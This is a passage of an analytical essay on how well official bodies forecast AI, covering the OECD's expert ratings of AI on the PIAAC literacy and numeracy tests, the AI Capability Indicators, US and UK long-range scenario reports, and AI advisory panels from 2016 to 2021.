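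The 2021 panel also focused on the right technology. Its discussion of literacy centred on large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, whereas the Japanese survey of 2019 had spread the same abilities across separate topics. But the experts did not foresee how widely useful such a model would be. They broadly agreed that systems trained on enough similar material could answer most PIAAC questions one type at a time, but would have no practical use beyond the test. The more optimistic experts thought "shallow" processing, such as picking the passage whose wording best matched the question, would often be enough. The pessimists thought the whole test required a system that interpreted meaning, and that this would take major advances. Yet a year later, ChatGPT ran on an upgraded version of GPT-3, the model the panel had discussed.

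### Why the numeracy score fell

The experts' rating of AI's numeracy fell from 80% to 66% between the two studies. Despite the lower rating, they thought its ability had probably changed little, because few researchers had been working on everyday problems that mix words, numbers and pictures.

The OECD's main explanation for the experts' disagreement is that they had different systems in mind. One question shows a travelling salesperson's logbook and asks for the expenses due for the last trip. The answer is the miles driven times a rate, plus a fixed daily allowance. Some experts rated AI highly because they reasoned that a team could train a system on many similar tables. Others agreed that this question might be solvable, but rated AI low because they doubted that a single system could also handle all the maps, charts and measuring problems in the test. The instructions specified a single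 system, but some experts still treated each type of question as a separate problem. This confusion affected the numeracy ratings more than the literacy ratings because numeracy questions come in more formats.

Vasile Rus, a language-processing researcher at the University of Memphis, gave AI an average numeracy rating of 70% in 2016 and 2% in 2021. He explained that he had assumed a much more general system the second time.

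Rus alone cannot account for the fall, though. Four of the other five experts who sat on both panels gave AI higher numeracy ratings in 2021 than in 2016, and the fifth barely changed. If the OECD had counted only the six returning experts' votes, the score would have risen at the higher levels of difficulty, from 54% to 93% at Level 3, because the majority would have outvoted Rus. New members therefore account for much of the fall in the published score. Of the five people in the later study who gave AI an average of 20% or less, only Rus had taken part in 2016.

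The experts reached a two-thirds majority on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, compared with 48 of the 57 literacy questions. A single vote often decided whether a question counted as solved, so small changes in the votes had large effects on the rating. The OECD calls the fall in the numeracy rating "implausible" and advises caution with the numeracy results.

### When generality is the uncertain thing

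In September 2022 the OECD tried to fix the numeracy study by recruiting four specialists in AI and mathematics. It gave them a fuller description of the test with nine sample questions, and asked each to describe one system that could complete the whole test. It also replaced the million-dollar budget with that of a major commercial project. The specialists said the task was now clear, but their ratings still ranged from very low to mostly positive.

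This time the specialists differed over how to treat the year allowed for preparation. Companies had recently released language models tuned for mathematics, such as Google's Minerva, and progress was fast. Three of the specialists gave middling to high ratings because they expected a team starting work then to succeed within the year. The fourth rated only existing techniques and gave low ratings. All four agreed that AI could not yet pass the test but probably would within about a year. A reader who saw only the ratings would have missed this shared forecast.

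Members of the first panel also proposed three ways to build a system for the whole numeracy test. One of the optimists suggested a set of specialised programs, with a sorting program to send each question to the right one. An expert with middling ratings suggested separate components for language, images and reasoning. Some of those who gave low ratings suggested a single model trained on many tasks and many kinds of data at once, which they thought would reason better but was still at an early stage. This last proposal comes closest to what companies went on to build, such as GPT-4. Some of the experts who seemed most sceptical therefore best anticipated the design of later systems, which the published average ratings do not show.

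Asking "Can AI answer this question?" combines whether anyone could build a system for that type of question with whether one system could answer it along with everything else. For most of AI's history, researchers could often build the specialised system but not the general one. General-purpose language models mattered because they began to close that gap. Averaging a "yes" about one kind of system with a "no" about the other doesn't give a meaningful estimate of either, so a survey needs separate questions about the two to detect such a change. It also needs a question about how soon the general system will catch up with the specialised ones.

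The OECD asked experts to imagine a research team spending a year adapting AI to one test. As a result, they did not have to consider the most disruptive possibility, a product that millions of people could use for reading and arithmetic without adapting it.

### What happened when models took a test

The OECD has also tested models on questions from PISA, its tests for 15-year-olds. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its release, correctly answered 73% of the reading questions and 66% of the science questions. Less than six months later, GPT-4 correctly answered 85% and 84%. Both models did better than the average student in each subject.

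GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much weaker at mathematics. The OECD found that GPT-3.5 answered 35% of the PISA mathematics tasks and GPT-4 answered 40%, while students averaged 51%. An OECD article reprinted by the website EdCentral gives the models' scores as 28% and 46% instead. GPT-4 scored below the average student in both sets of figures.

These results support the experts' literacy ratings fairly well, since the panel's 80% falls between the two models' reading scores. Science allows a closer comparison, because experts rated 20 published PISA science questions in 2022. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) reports that the experts were on average 61% confident that AI could solve the questions, close to GPT-3.5's score of 66%. Average confidence and the share of correct answers are different measures, so the match may be partly luck.

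The mathematics ratings look too high, at least for models that had not been adapted to the test. The panel rated AI above the average adult in PIAAC numeracy, at 66% against 57%, but GPT-3.5 scored well below the average student in PISA mathematics. These are different tests, and a year of preparation might have closed the gap. Still, the experts who required a general system would have given an education ministry a better idea of the AI that pupils would have on their phones in 2023.

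The forecast for 2026 concerns PIAAC itself. Giving a current model all 113 questions would test the forecast directly, but it is unclear whether anyone has done so. The OECD's *The relevance of information-processing skills in rapidly changing societies*, which presents the 2023 round of PIAAC, still relies on the experts' ratings for what AI can do, and adds that language models should solve all of the survey's tasks "within a few years".

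AI's results on the comprehension tests that Stanford HAI follows suggest that the literacy forecast was right or very nearly right, since models now read harder documents than the hardest PIAAC passages. Numeracy is less certain. Models can easily do the arithmetic, but many of the questions depend on interpreting images, which models are weak at, as their trouble with analogue clocks also shows. Experts in the OECD's study had already noticed this kind of problem when they gave AI their lowest rating on a question that asks how many bottles are in a picture, because packaging hides parts of the bottles. A model might therefore fail a few PIAAC questions that most adults find trivial.

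A few such failures would not make the forecast a bad one. Under the majority rule, "100%" means that most experts expected AI to succeed on each question, though several may have had doubts about any given question. The forecast also looked only four or five years ahead, and by then AI had at least come close to 100%.

### Strengths and limits of the method

The OECD's method has a large advantage over most official foresight because the test stays the same. A question about travel expenses keeps its meaning from one survey to the next, while words such as "natural" or "human-level" can change theirs. People take the test too, so a minister can understand the result without knowing anything about AI. *Setting the stage*, the OECD's introduction to the study, adds that detailed questions leave experts with fewer assumptions to make, although the numeracy panel still disagreed about a large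 one.

The short horizon also helped. The experts told the OECD that they were used to looking three to five years ahead because they do so when applying for research grants. The 2021 forecast was closer to events than the 2016 one. Repeating the exercise also let the OECD see the rise in reading ability as it happened and discover that the numeracy ratings were unreliable. A single survey in 2021 would have given 66% for numeracy, with no earlier figure to cast doubt on it.

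The panel of eleven was small, and the OECD found most of its new members in 2021 through recommendations from the first group. To recruit more widely for the PISA science ratings, the OECD invited more than 180 new experts and offered various incentives, and 33 took part. The larger group was somewhat less confident than the core panel, at 45% against 56% on the hardest questions, but their ratings were broadly similar. A bigger panel would make the score less dependent on any one vote, but it would not have settled what kind of AI system the experts should imagine.

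A person who can answer school-type questions can usually do similar things at work, but a machine may have learned to pass the test and little else. The OECD warned about this "overfitting" in 2023. ChatGPT showed that tests can also understate what a machine can do, since it was useful for far more than a reading test measures.

The ratings also do not predict whether anyone will use AI. The OECD did not ask the experts about prices, regulation or whether employers would trust the software, all of which affect how fast AI spreads. The OECD calculated that 59% of workers read daily at work and do so no better than AI was rated. This figure is separate from the OECD's estimates of jobs in danger, which use other methods. In the same data, fewer than 1% of workers read daily but used none of eight other general skills, such as writing, problem solving or physical work, while 36% read daily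 and used at least five of them.

The OECD collected the forecasts before ChatGPT but published them in 2023, when they were less useful as a warning because governments could already see the product for themselves. Education ministries could have started planning in 2017, when the report on the pilot put AI's reading and mathematics at about the standard of a Level 2 adult. More than half of adults in OECD countries are at Level 2 or below.

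The method gave no way to predict the politics of catastrophic risk, because reading and mathematics tests do not measure anything related to it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation concerned with large-scale dangers from AI, was one of the four specialists in September 2022, but the OECD had recruited him to judge whether AI could do adult arithmetic.

### The AI Capability Indicators

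In June 2025 the OECD introduced a broader measure, the AI Capability Indicators. The nine indicators cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, from tasks that computers have long done easily (Level 1) to matching every aspect of the human ability (Level 5).

The new method fixes some faults of the old one. Experts now work from the results of technical tests of existing systems, so they don't have to imagine what a research team might build in a year. The indicators cover physical and social abilities that a written test leaves out. The OECD also distinguishes between kinds of AI. Its *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts creativity at Level 3 because of AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games, although language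 models are typically at Level 2.

The OECD accepted less precision in its indicators. It rated AI at Level 2 or 3 on all nine abilities, from conversation to picking up objects, and acknowledges that this results from how it built the scales. They run from the earliest programs to full human equivalence, so AI can improve a great deal within one level. The PIAAC ratings had shown AI's reading ability rising by 25 points in five years, but a similar improvement might not change an indicator at all. The levels also have no dates attached, so the indicators describe AI's present abilities without forecasting future ones.

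The experts' ratings of current AI were soon out of date. They had settled them in November 2024, seven months before publication. In those months companies released stronger "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, including OpenAI's o3 and China's DeepSeek R1. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, which announced the indicators, left assessment of both models to the next edition and concluded that AI was "still well behind humans across all scales".

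The judgements about reasoning went out of date fastest. The experts rated language at the bottom of Level 3, partly because language models could not "engage in well-formed analytical reasoning", and they considered an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model too unreliable to change their view of problem solving. AI won its Olympiad gold in the same year that the OECD published these judgements. The ratings for physical work have remained more accurate. The OECD rated robots at Level 2, meaning that they could do simple tasks in orderly surroundings, which is consistent with their poor results in real homes.

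The OECD called the indicators a beta version, asked researchers to challenge them, and promised an update in early 2026. Even with an on-time update, the first ratings would have stood for more than a year. That delay matters more now that the OECD (2026) has matched the indicators to occupations to measure which jobs are most exposed to which kinds of AI, because a rating that is too low could make a job look safer than it is.

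## Long-range scenario reports from intelligence and defence bodies

Intelligence and defence staffs who write about 2035 or 2050 must cover AI in a single volume alongside birth rates, sea levels, trade and war. They have no fixed set of questions for judging it, such as the 113 that the OECD's experts used. The best-known series are *Global Trends*, by the US National Intelligence Council, and *Global Strategic Trends*, by the UK Ministry of Defence. The editions from 2012 to 2021 mostly describe intelligent machines running robots, sifting data, guiding weapons and watching citizens.

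### How the authors build a future

According to the foreword of *Global Trends 2040* (2021), National Intelligence Council staff reread earlier editions for lessons, commissioned research, and consulted people ranging from high school students in Washington to business leaders in Asia. They then wrote about "structural forces" in demographics, the environment, economics and technology, which they thought they could project with some confidence, and about how societies and states might respond, which they thought much less certain. Finally, they combined possible outcomes of several key uncertainties into five scenarios for 2040.

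The choice of uncertainties largely determines what the scenarios can show. A writer might choose two, such as whether China and the United States trade freely and whether rich countries help poor ones. Two answers to each question give four worlds, and the writer invents a history leading to each. Everything else changes little from one world to the next, so if the speed of AI progress is not one of the two uncertainties, AI will not advance much faster than expected in any of the four worlds.

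Britain's long-range scenario reports come from the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank. The fifth edition of its *Global Strategic Trends* (2014) looked ahead to 2045. It took no account of events after 30 April 2014 and did not represent official policy. Technology was not one of its thirteen broad themes because the centre thought it important enough to discuss under every subject, which makes it hard to find out what the ministry expected of AI itself. For the sixth edition, in 2018, the ministry plotted 16 "focus areas" on a chart of impact against uncertainty.

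The people consulted also influence the result. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* has three pages of acknowledgements, and most of the scholars named there specialise in politics and international relations, including John Ikenberry, Robert Jervis and John Mearsheimer. A few people had worked closer to computing, such as DJ Patil, a former chief data scientist of the US government, and Jason Matheny, who had founded a Georgetown University centre on security and emerging technology. The organisations include think tanks, universities, defence contractors and foreign foresight units, but no company that was building large language models. The Council could not thank everyone and did consult unnamed business leaders, so the list is only weak evidence that it consulted no such company. Still, the absence of these companies from the list resembles the shortage of company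 researchers in Japan's surveys.

### Robots and factories, 2012 to 2018

In its 2012 edition, which looked ahead to 2030, the Council sorted the technologies it considered most important into four groups: information, automation and manufacturing, resources, and health. It expected an era of "big data" in information, and robots, self-driving vehicles and 3D printing in automation. It would have been unreasonable to expect a description of ChatGPT in 2012, when researchers had only just shown that large neural networks could beat other methods at recognising photographs and the transformer was still five years away.

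Two years later, a British report made bolder forecasts about machines. *Horizon scanning global strategic trends* (2014), a Cabinet Office blog post that introduced the report to other departments, highlighted its forecast that by 2045 "unmanned systems", which do complex tasks without a human operator's direct involvement, would probably be as common as computers were in 2014. Robots might also work in care, customer service, surgery and combat. The International Business Times highlighted the report's suggestion that people might be able to communicate directly from brain to brain by 2045.

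The forecast about unmanned systems has held up well on the battlefield, since both sides in Ukraine have used drones in enormous numbers. It has held up less well in the home, where robots still failed at most tasks in 2025. The forecast also expected robots to work in customer service. Software that answers customers' questions arrived decades before 2045, but it didn't need a robot.

The National Intelligence Council gave AI a more prominent place in January 2017, before the transformer was published. Its summary listed technology as one of seven key trends, warning that automation and AI "threaten to change industries faster than economies can adjust". The Council was mainly thinking of factories, and expected simple manufacturing, long the first step out of poverty for developing countries, to need fewer and fewer unskilled workers. It thought skilled labourers and service workers would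 probably have the best opportunities in China and Europe, where it projected the largest falls in the working-age population.

That warning deserves some credit, because it named AI, gave a horizon of 2035 and focused on the speed of change. But the Council expected AI to enter the economy through manufacturing, so a labour ministry that acted on the 2017 report would have prepared its machine operators before its translators. The systems that spread fastest after 2022 wrote text and computer code, which is service work.

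Of these reports, the 2018 British edition ranked AI highest. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, "Harnessing artificial intelligence" comes first in a chart's numbered list of 16 focus areas, ahead of the spread of weapons of mass effect. On its page for the report, the ministry describes all 16 as areas where the potential for "profound change to humanity" is high. A year later, Japan's experts attached much less importance to machine-written text.

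The ministry was vaguer about what it expected AI to do. A preview for the University of Queensland's Centre for Policy Futures said that AI was "coming of age" and that growth in computing power, connectivity and data was automating many mid-skilled jobs, with China's purchases of industrial robots as an example. GO-Science's *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow* (2018) summarised the report for other officials in similar terms, saying that exponential growth in processing power and data was driving AI that could solve increasingly complex problems. That describes the cause of the later advances quite accurately, since companies built language models by using far more computing power and data. The summary made clear that AI would matter a great deal, but did not predict that it would do so by producing language.

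It is hard to establish whether any of this led to action. The best record concerns the 2014 edition, when a team at the Cabinet Office arranged for directors from across Whitehall to hear from the authors and add their own departments' views. Senior people therefore read and discussed the report, which is more than many foresight documents achieve, but this does not show that it affected any decisions. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 is not good evidence that the high ranking of AI in 2018 led to action, because a different part of government organised the summit and ministers announced it after ChatGPT had made the subject unavoidable.

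### What the Council wrote about AI in 2021

The technology chapter of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* is the best test of this kind of report, because it came out in March 2021, the year after GPT-3. After consulting "technology leaders", the Council chose to look closely at AI, biotechnology, and materials and manufacturing, and it discussed AI first. It expected AI to benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040, with better healthcare, safer transport, personalised education, higher crop yields and improved software for everyday tasks.

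The chapter defines AI as a range from narrow AI to AGI. A chart running from 1970 to 2060 describes narrow AI as systems that "perform one specific task" and gives six examples: airplane autopilots, antilock brakes, spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. It describes AGI as systems that "match or exceed human capability and intelligence", and notes that AGI's "emergence and capability are unclear".

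GPT-3 fit neither category on the chart. It could translate, summarise and write simple programs, but it was nowhere near matching people across the full range of tasks. The definition in the text describes a range, which leaves room for systems in between, but the Council put nothing there. A planner using the chart would have expected a long series of single-purpose systems followed, perhaps, by one with human-level ability at an unknown date.

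The chapter focuses on data. Under the heading "Data Will Be King", the Council predicted that organisations dependent on AI would need massive amounts of data, and that those already collecting and selling it would have an advantage. It imagined a "hyperconnected world" in which cameras and other sensors feed AI systems that monitor people, vehicles and infrastructure. It warned that "privacy and anonymity may effectively disappear" and that authoritarian governments would probably use the new tools to watch and even control their populations. It expected AI to improve weapons and defences, and its use in war to increase the risk of unintended escalation.

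These were reasonable extensions of what AI did best in the late 2010s, which was to recognise things. Part of an intelligence officer's job is to notice technology that would interest a police state, and a system that can pick a face out of a crowd fits that description better than one that can draft a letter. The Council's professional concerns may therefore have steered it towards recognition and away from generation, although they also led it to the one kind of generation that it discussed at length.

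The Council expected companies and other organisations to have powerful tools for manipulating video, and warned that synthetic media produced in real time could distort truth "at a scale and speed that dwarfs current disinformation challenges". This was a fair description of one consequence of generative AI, published about 20 months before ChatGPT. But deepfakes already existed in 2021, so the Council was extending a known trend, and it did not describe a general-purpose system that could also help with tasks such as writing a school essay. It would be fair to give the Council half credit for naming the development, though Japan's survey earned half credit for a different reason.

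The Council was largely right about the circumstances in which language models arrived. It expected the time needed to develop and deploy a technology to shrink from decades to years or less, and ChatGPT spread within weeks. It foresaw a contest for technological dominance tied to the rivalry between the United States and China. It also observed that large technology companies increasingly had resources and influence to match those of some states, and that their interests "do not naturally align" with national ones, which was relevant to anyone negotiating with an AI company in 2023.

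The chapter gives almost no dates for AI apart from the 2040 horizon. The Council cited figures in other areas, such as an estimate that the internet of things would grow from 10 billion connected objects in 2018 to 64 billion by 2025, but gave no comparable figure for what AI would be able to do in any year.

The chapter ends with a paragraph on existential risks, threats that could damage life on a global scale. The Council's human-made examples included "runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons, or nuclear war". It called such events improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but thought that planning for them could still provide some resilience.

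The Council, an American intelligence body, mentioned loss of control over AI in the same sentence as nuclear war two and a half years before the summit in Britain. Few of the forecasts discussed so far come close to naming that danger. However, the Council did not foresee catastrophic-risk politics, because it did not suggest that governments would soon hold summits on the subject or negotiate about it. It also gave the danger very low priority, with only two words in the last paragraph of a chapter whose AI pages deal with jobs, data, privacy, ethics and war.

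### Five futures in which AI stays in the background

AI is not the main driver of any of the five scenarios in the 2021 report. In "A World Adrift", states ignore international rules and China gains from the West's troubles. In "Competitive Coexistence", China and the United States trade heavily while competing for influence. In "Separate Silos", the world is split into economic and security blocs. In "Tragedy and Mobilization", the European Union and China respond to a global food catastrophe by leading a coalition on climate and poverty. The National Intelligence Council's summaries of these four scenarios do not mention AI.

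Of the scenarios in the National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040*, technology matters most in the first, "Renaissance of Democracies", which is written as a history looking back from 2040. After the success of COVID-19 vaccines, democracies pool their research, which leads to an economic boom that restores trust in government. AI appears only twice, both times in a list, and the plot would work with another technology in its place. The first list pairs AI with biotechnology as a focus of research, and the second includes it with robotics, energy storage and 3D printing among the fields in which the democracies lead by the mid-2030s.

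The five worlds differ mainly in which powers lead and how far they cooperate, so a planner who tested a policy against all five would never have had to consider what to do if AI improved or spread very quickly. It was still reasonable for an intelligence agency to be unsure about leadership and cooperation, and these may matter more than AI by 2040.

Soon after the democratic scenario came out, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists noted that it rested on many assumptions, some of them unstated. In the scenario, leading scientists and entrepreneurs flee China and Russia for the West, but American immigration rules at the time made it hard for foreign AI specialists to stay after their studies. If the government wanted that future, its rules were working against it. Aftergood thought such discrepancies could make the report "useful instead of merely interesting".

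He was more doubtful that freedom guarantees better technology, and pointed to Russia's inventive work on military robots. China's record in AI has since given more reason for doubt. In the scenario, years of tightening control have stifled Chinese innovation, but in early 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. The claim about China could still come true by 2040, but at present it looks like the least plausible part of the scenario.

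### Can a scenario be wrong?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who is known for measuring how well experts predict, criticised *Global Trends* in *Foreign Policy* in 2012. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) reproduces part of their article. They wrote that even five years ahead, most experts do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps". The Council was trying to forecast 15 to 20 years ahead, and they doubted that anyone could do much better than chance at that distance. They complained that the reports made it impossible to test this, and wanted the Council to give explicit probabilities.

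They contrasted two of the Council's earlier predictions. The 1997 edition said that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, which is easy to check and came true after an American-led invasion. A later edition expected a "multipolar" world by 2025, but a critic and an admirer could disagree about whether that happened.

Most of the statements about AI are of the second kind. City Security Magazine's *Global Strategic Trends for security* quotes the 2018 British report's judgement that the effect of AI on jobs "may be disruptive, at least in the short term". Because of the word "may", the statement is consistent with mass unemployment, a temporary loss of work for copywriters, or no disruption at all. The Council's remark that the emergence of AGI is unclear has the same defect, because it would remain true until AGI appeared.

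Probabilities would have helped most with "runaway AI", which the Council called a low-probability event without saying how low. A minister could reasonably leave the matter to researchers if the chance of losing control of AI by 2040 were one in ten thousand, but should ask for a plan if it were one in fifty. The Council's wording fits both figures, so it doesn't help a minister decide which to do.

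The producers usually answer that they do not predict. In its foreword, the National Intelligence Council wrote that the scenarios were meant "to widen the aperture as to the possibilities", and it presented its analysis "with humility, knowing that invariably the future will unfold" in unforeseen ways. Duck of Minerva's *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a reply to Horowitz and Tetlock on a blog about international relations, partly supports this position. Like the National Academies, it questions whether accuracy is the right measure, since governments may act on a forecast and so make it false. It adds that precise odds might give officials unfounded faith in their view of the future and lead them into serious mistakes. It also suggests that such exercises probably reveal more about the present than about the future, because they force analysts to spell out their assumptions.

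Horowitz and Tetlock had anticipated part of this, arguing that even if they were 80 or 90% sure that the reports could not be improved, it would be worth spending a few million dollars on experiments to find out, because the government makes decisions worth billions. The arithmetic supports them if the reports influence those decisions at all. If more accurate probabilities saved 0.1% of a ten-billion-dollar programme, the saving would be ten million dollars. A 10% chance of that saving is worth a million dollars, and the government runs many such programmes. However, the blog's author doubted that policymakers took much from the reports, and making the reports more accurate has no value if policymakers take nothing from them.

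The producers' reply works as a defence of a single scenario. The Council never said that a global food catastrophe would occur, so it should not be marked down if none does. The reply is much weaker as a defence of the technology chapter, where the Council repeatedly wrote "will" and claimed a reasonable degree of confidence. "AI will transform almost all industries" is a prediction, whatever the foreword says, and so far it looks like a good one. If the Council gets credit for that sentence, its chart with no place for GPT-3 should count against it.

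The reply also does not defend the set of scenarios as a whole. The Council meant them to widen people's view of what might happen, but the 2021 set left out rapid progress in AI. A critic can show this failure without assigning a probability to any scenario.

The probabilities that Horowitz and Tetlock proposed would not have fixed this omission, because forecasters can attach a probability only to a question that somebody has asked. If the Council had put odds on every sentence in its 2021 report, it would have produced well-defined forecasts about surveillance, deepfakes and the internet of things, but none about a single program that writes, translates and codes. Forecasting tournaments score probabilities, but they too depend on whoever writes the questions.

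An earlier edition warned of terrorism against American military and diplomatic facilities abroad, but mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor an attack on American soil. Horowitz told The Washington Times (2012) that analysts had seen the trend, but "there wasn't enough imagination" to see that something like the attacks of September 2001 could happen. In 2021, the Council similarly saw that AI was becoming more powerful and widespread, but did not anticipate the form in which most people would first encounter it.

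A common remedy for this lack of imagination is to include wild cards, improbable events with very large effects, but they come from the same imaginations as the rest of the report. The 2012 edition listed eight "black swans", including a severe pandemic, a solar storm and the collapse of the euro, but none about AI. In 2017 the National Intelligence Council included invented newspaper headlines to show how trends might combine into a shock. In one, dated November 2018, a hacker called "Robin Hoodhacker" paralyses online shopping by changing the balances of people's accounts by as much as $100,000.

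Forecasting a wild card may do little good even if it comes true. The National Intelligence Council noted in 2021 that earlier editions of its report had forecast new diseases and imagined a pandemic, but admitted that it had "lacked a full picture" of how disruptive one could be. Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Geopolitical Forecasting How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future*, attributed hundreds of thousands of American deaths to the failure to anticipate and prepare for the coronavirus despite signs that a pandemic was likely, and considered government forecasting still underdeveloped. Several warnings over many years did not get the country ready for a pandemic, so a two-word mention of runaway AI was never likely to achieve much.

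### After ChatGPT

In October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit, GO-Science published a paper on the future risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. GO-Science judged that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from such systems if people lost control of them, but added that many experts thought this very unlikely. The 2021 US report had mentioned this danger in two words.

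GO-Science built the five scenarios for 2030 that followed around how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and how countries get on with one another. Only the last of these resembles the questions behind the American scenarios of 2021. Besides "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and "AI Disappoints", already mentioned, the scenarios are "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "AI 'Wild West'". The choice of uncertainties matters because it meant that a civil servant using any of the five had to think about what AI itself might do.

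These scenarios are about AI and look only six or seven years ahead, so events can already contradict them. In "AI Disappoints", the technology improves only a little beyond what people expected in 2023, and investors lose patience. The Olympiad gold of 2025 and the rapid improvement of agents by April 2026 do not fit that scenario. It could still prove right about adoption or profits, but its account of what AI can do is wrong. This is not a failed forecast, because GO-Science never predicted that AI would disappoint.

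British defence planners also knew about ChatGPT but took a different course. The seventh edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) lists the growing dependence of societies and economies on automation and AI as one of 22 trends. The ministry's page for the report describes its five scenarios as "hypothetical pathways into a future world order". NATO's *Science and Technology Trends 2025–2045* includes a "Race for AI and Quantum Superiority" among its six major trends, and likewise treats AI as something states compete for.

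Ignorance of language models can't fully explain why AI stayed in the background of the reports from before 2022, because AI was still only one trend among many in reports written after the models became widely known. Defence staffs organise their scenarios around the world order because their readers plan for alliances and wars, and this may well be the right choice for those readers. But a government that wants early warning of a change in AI should not expect it from a report on the whole future of the world, and needs someone to write scenarios about AI.

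The United States has no published counterpart to the British edition of 2024. When Tulsi Gabbard abolished the Strategic Futures Group in August 2025, a draft of the next *Global Trends* already existed. According to ODNI's fact sheet, Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and found that it violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards" and promoted a political agenda contrary to all of the president's national security priorities. The fact sheet gives no examples. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* relays former officials' explanation to *The New York Times* that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the series ever had a political agenda.

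Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, called the accusations nonsensical in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, published in The National Interest. He argued that few intelligence products are further removed from current policy debates, since the reports look decades ahead and identify problems without recommending solutions. Outsiders cannot judge the charge of poor tradecraft without the draft. The other charge is strange to bring against a report about the future, because a president's priorities have no bearing on whether a trend is real.

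The 2025 edition would have been the first since ChatGPT, and would have shown whether the Council had added language models to its chart or expanded its two-word mention of runaway AI. According to the same fact sheet, Gabbard had told the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, to work on near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". A future administration could revive *Global Trends*, but it would have to start early, because each edition takes months of work by staff serving under the previous president.

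## What advisory panels and commissions said about general AI and language models

Advisory panels studied AI alone and could question researchers directly, whereas intelligence and defence staffs had to cover it within reports about the whole world. Between October 2016 and April 2018, four official bodies published reports on AI: the White House, a group of scientists advising the US Defense Department, the audit office of the US Congress, and a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. None of them gave readers reason to expect general AI soon, and all four based their advice mainly on systems that do one kind of job. A US national security commission reported in March 2021, and a month later the European Commission proposed a law based on much the same view of AI.

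### How a panel reaches its view

An advisory panel starts with a question from whoever appointed it, invites written evidence, hears experts it has chosen, and drafts a text that all its members can accept. If nine witnesses expect a technology in forty years and a tenth expects it in five, the panel will probably write that most experts think it is decades away, and readers can't tell how early the tenth date was. In a Delphi survey like Japan's, every expert gives a date, so the organizers can at least count the people who disagree.

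The process is easiest to follow in *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee's thirteen members received 223 written submissions, questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions, visited the AI company DeepMind and took a lesson in programming a neural network. When the House of Lords (2018) debated the report in November, the chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, thanked his colleagues for nine months of work and "such a high degree of unanimity". Unanimity helps a committee persuade ministers, but it is less useful for checking a forecast, because members can agree on a sentence while holding quite different views of how likely it is to come true.

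The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invited 21 experts to a two-day forum for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), but did not ask them to agree. It sent them a reading pack beforehand and a draft afterwards, and had two outside reviewers check the text. The report attributes a point to "forum participants" when more than one person made it, so the phrase could mean anything from two of the 21 experts to all of them.

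*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the White House's science policy body, the National Science and Technology Council, drew on five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for comments. Officials from twenty departments and agencies worked on it with White House staff, and a more senior committee then reviewed and endorsed the text. The Defense Department turned to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) lists 17 people who briefed the group in the summer of 2016. Only one of them, Peter Norvig of Google, worked for a company.

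These four groups relied on some of the same people and sources. John Launchbury, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, briefed JASON, and GAO took its account of AI's past and future from one of his presentations. The White House and JASON cited the same Stanford study of AI in 2030. Ken Forbus, who gave the OECD one of its three projections for 2026, also briefed JASON. Because of this overlap, the groups' similar conclusions are weaker evidence of what researchers in general believed than four independent conclusions would be.

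### The White House report of 2016

The White House's National Science and Technology Council distinguished Narrow AI, such as translation software and self-driving vehicles, from General AI, which had to match a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". It said a "broad chasm" seemed to separate the two. The council agreed with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades."

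In the covering letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer were more definite, calling it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years (by 2036).

The evidence in the same document was less settled. A footnote gives the range of expert opinion as "from 2030 to centuries from now". The White House also cited a survey in which half of the researchers thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Those researchers could call it "very unlikely" by 2036 only if they placed almost all of that probability between 2036 and 2040. The officials made a confident long-range forecast even though another footnote mentions a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead "rarely better than coin-flips".

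They did much better when they asked researchers what would show that General AI was getting closer. Some researchers would look for one system that could handle a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot able to do all the routine cleaning in a house. Others would look for a single method that replaced several specialised ones. Researchers most often mentioned the challenge of transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. The White House's example was a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian, much more quickly.

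This comes close to describing a general-purpose language model, four years before GPT-3. By 2020 a single model could translate, write verse and answer questions after one round of training on text, so at least the transfer milestone had been reached, and the merging of methods was well under way. The cleaning robot had not arrived by 2025. The White House deserves credit for naming the development, though it presented transfer learning as a sign that General AI was coming, not as something that would itself change schools and offices.

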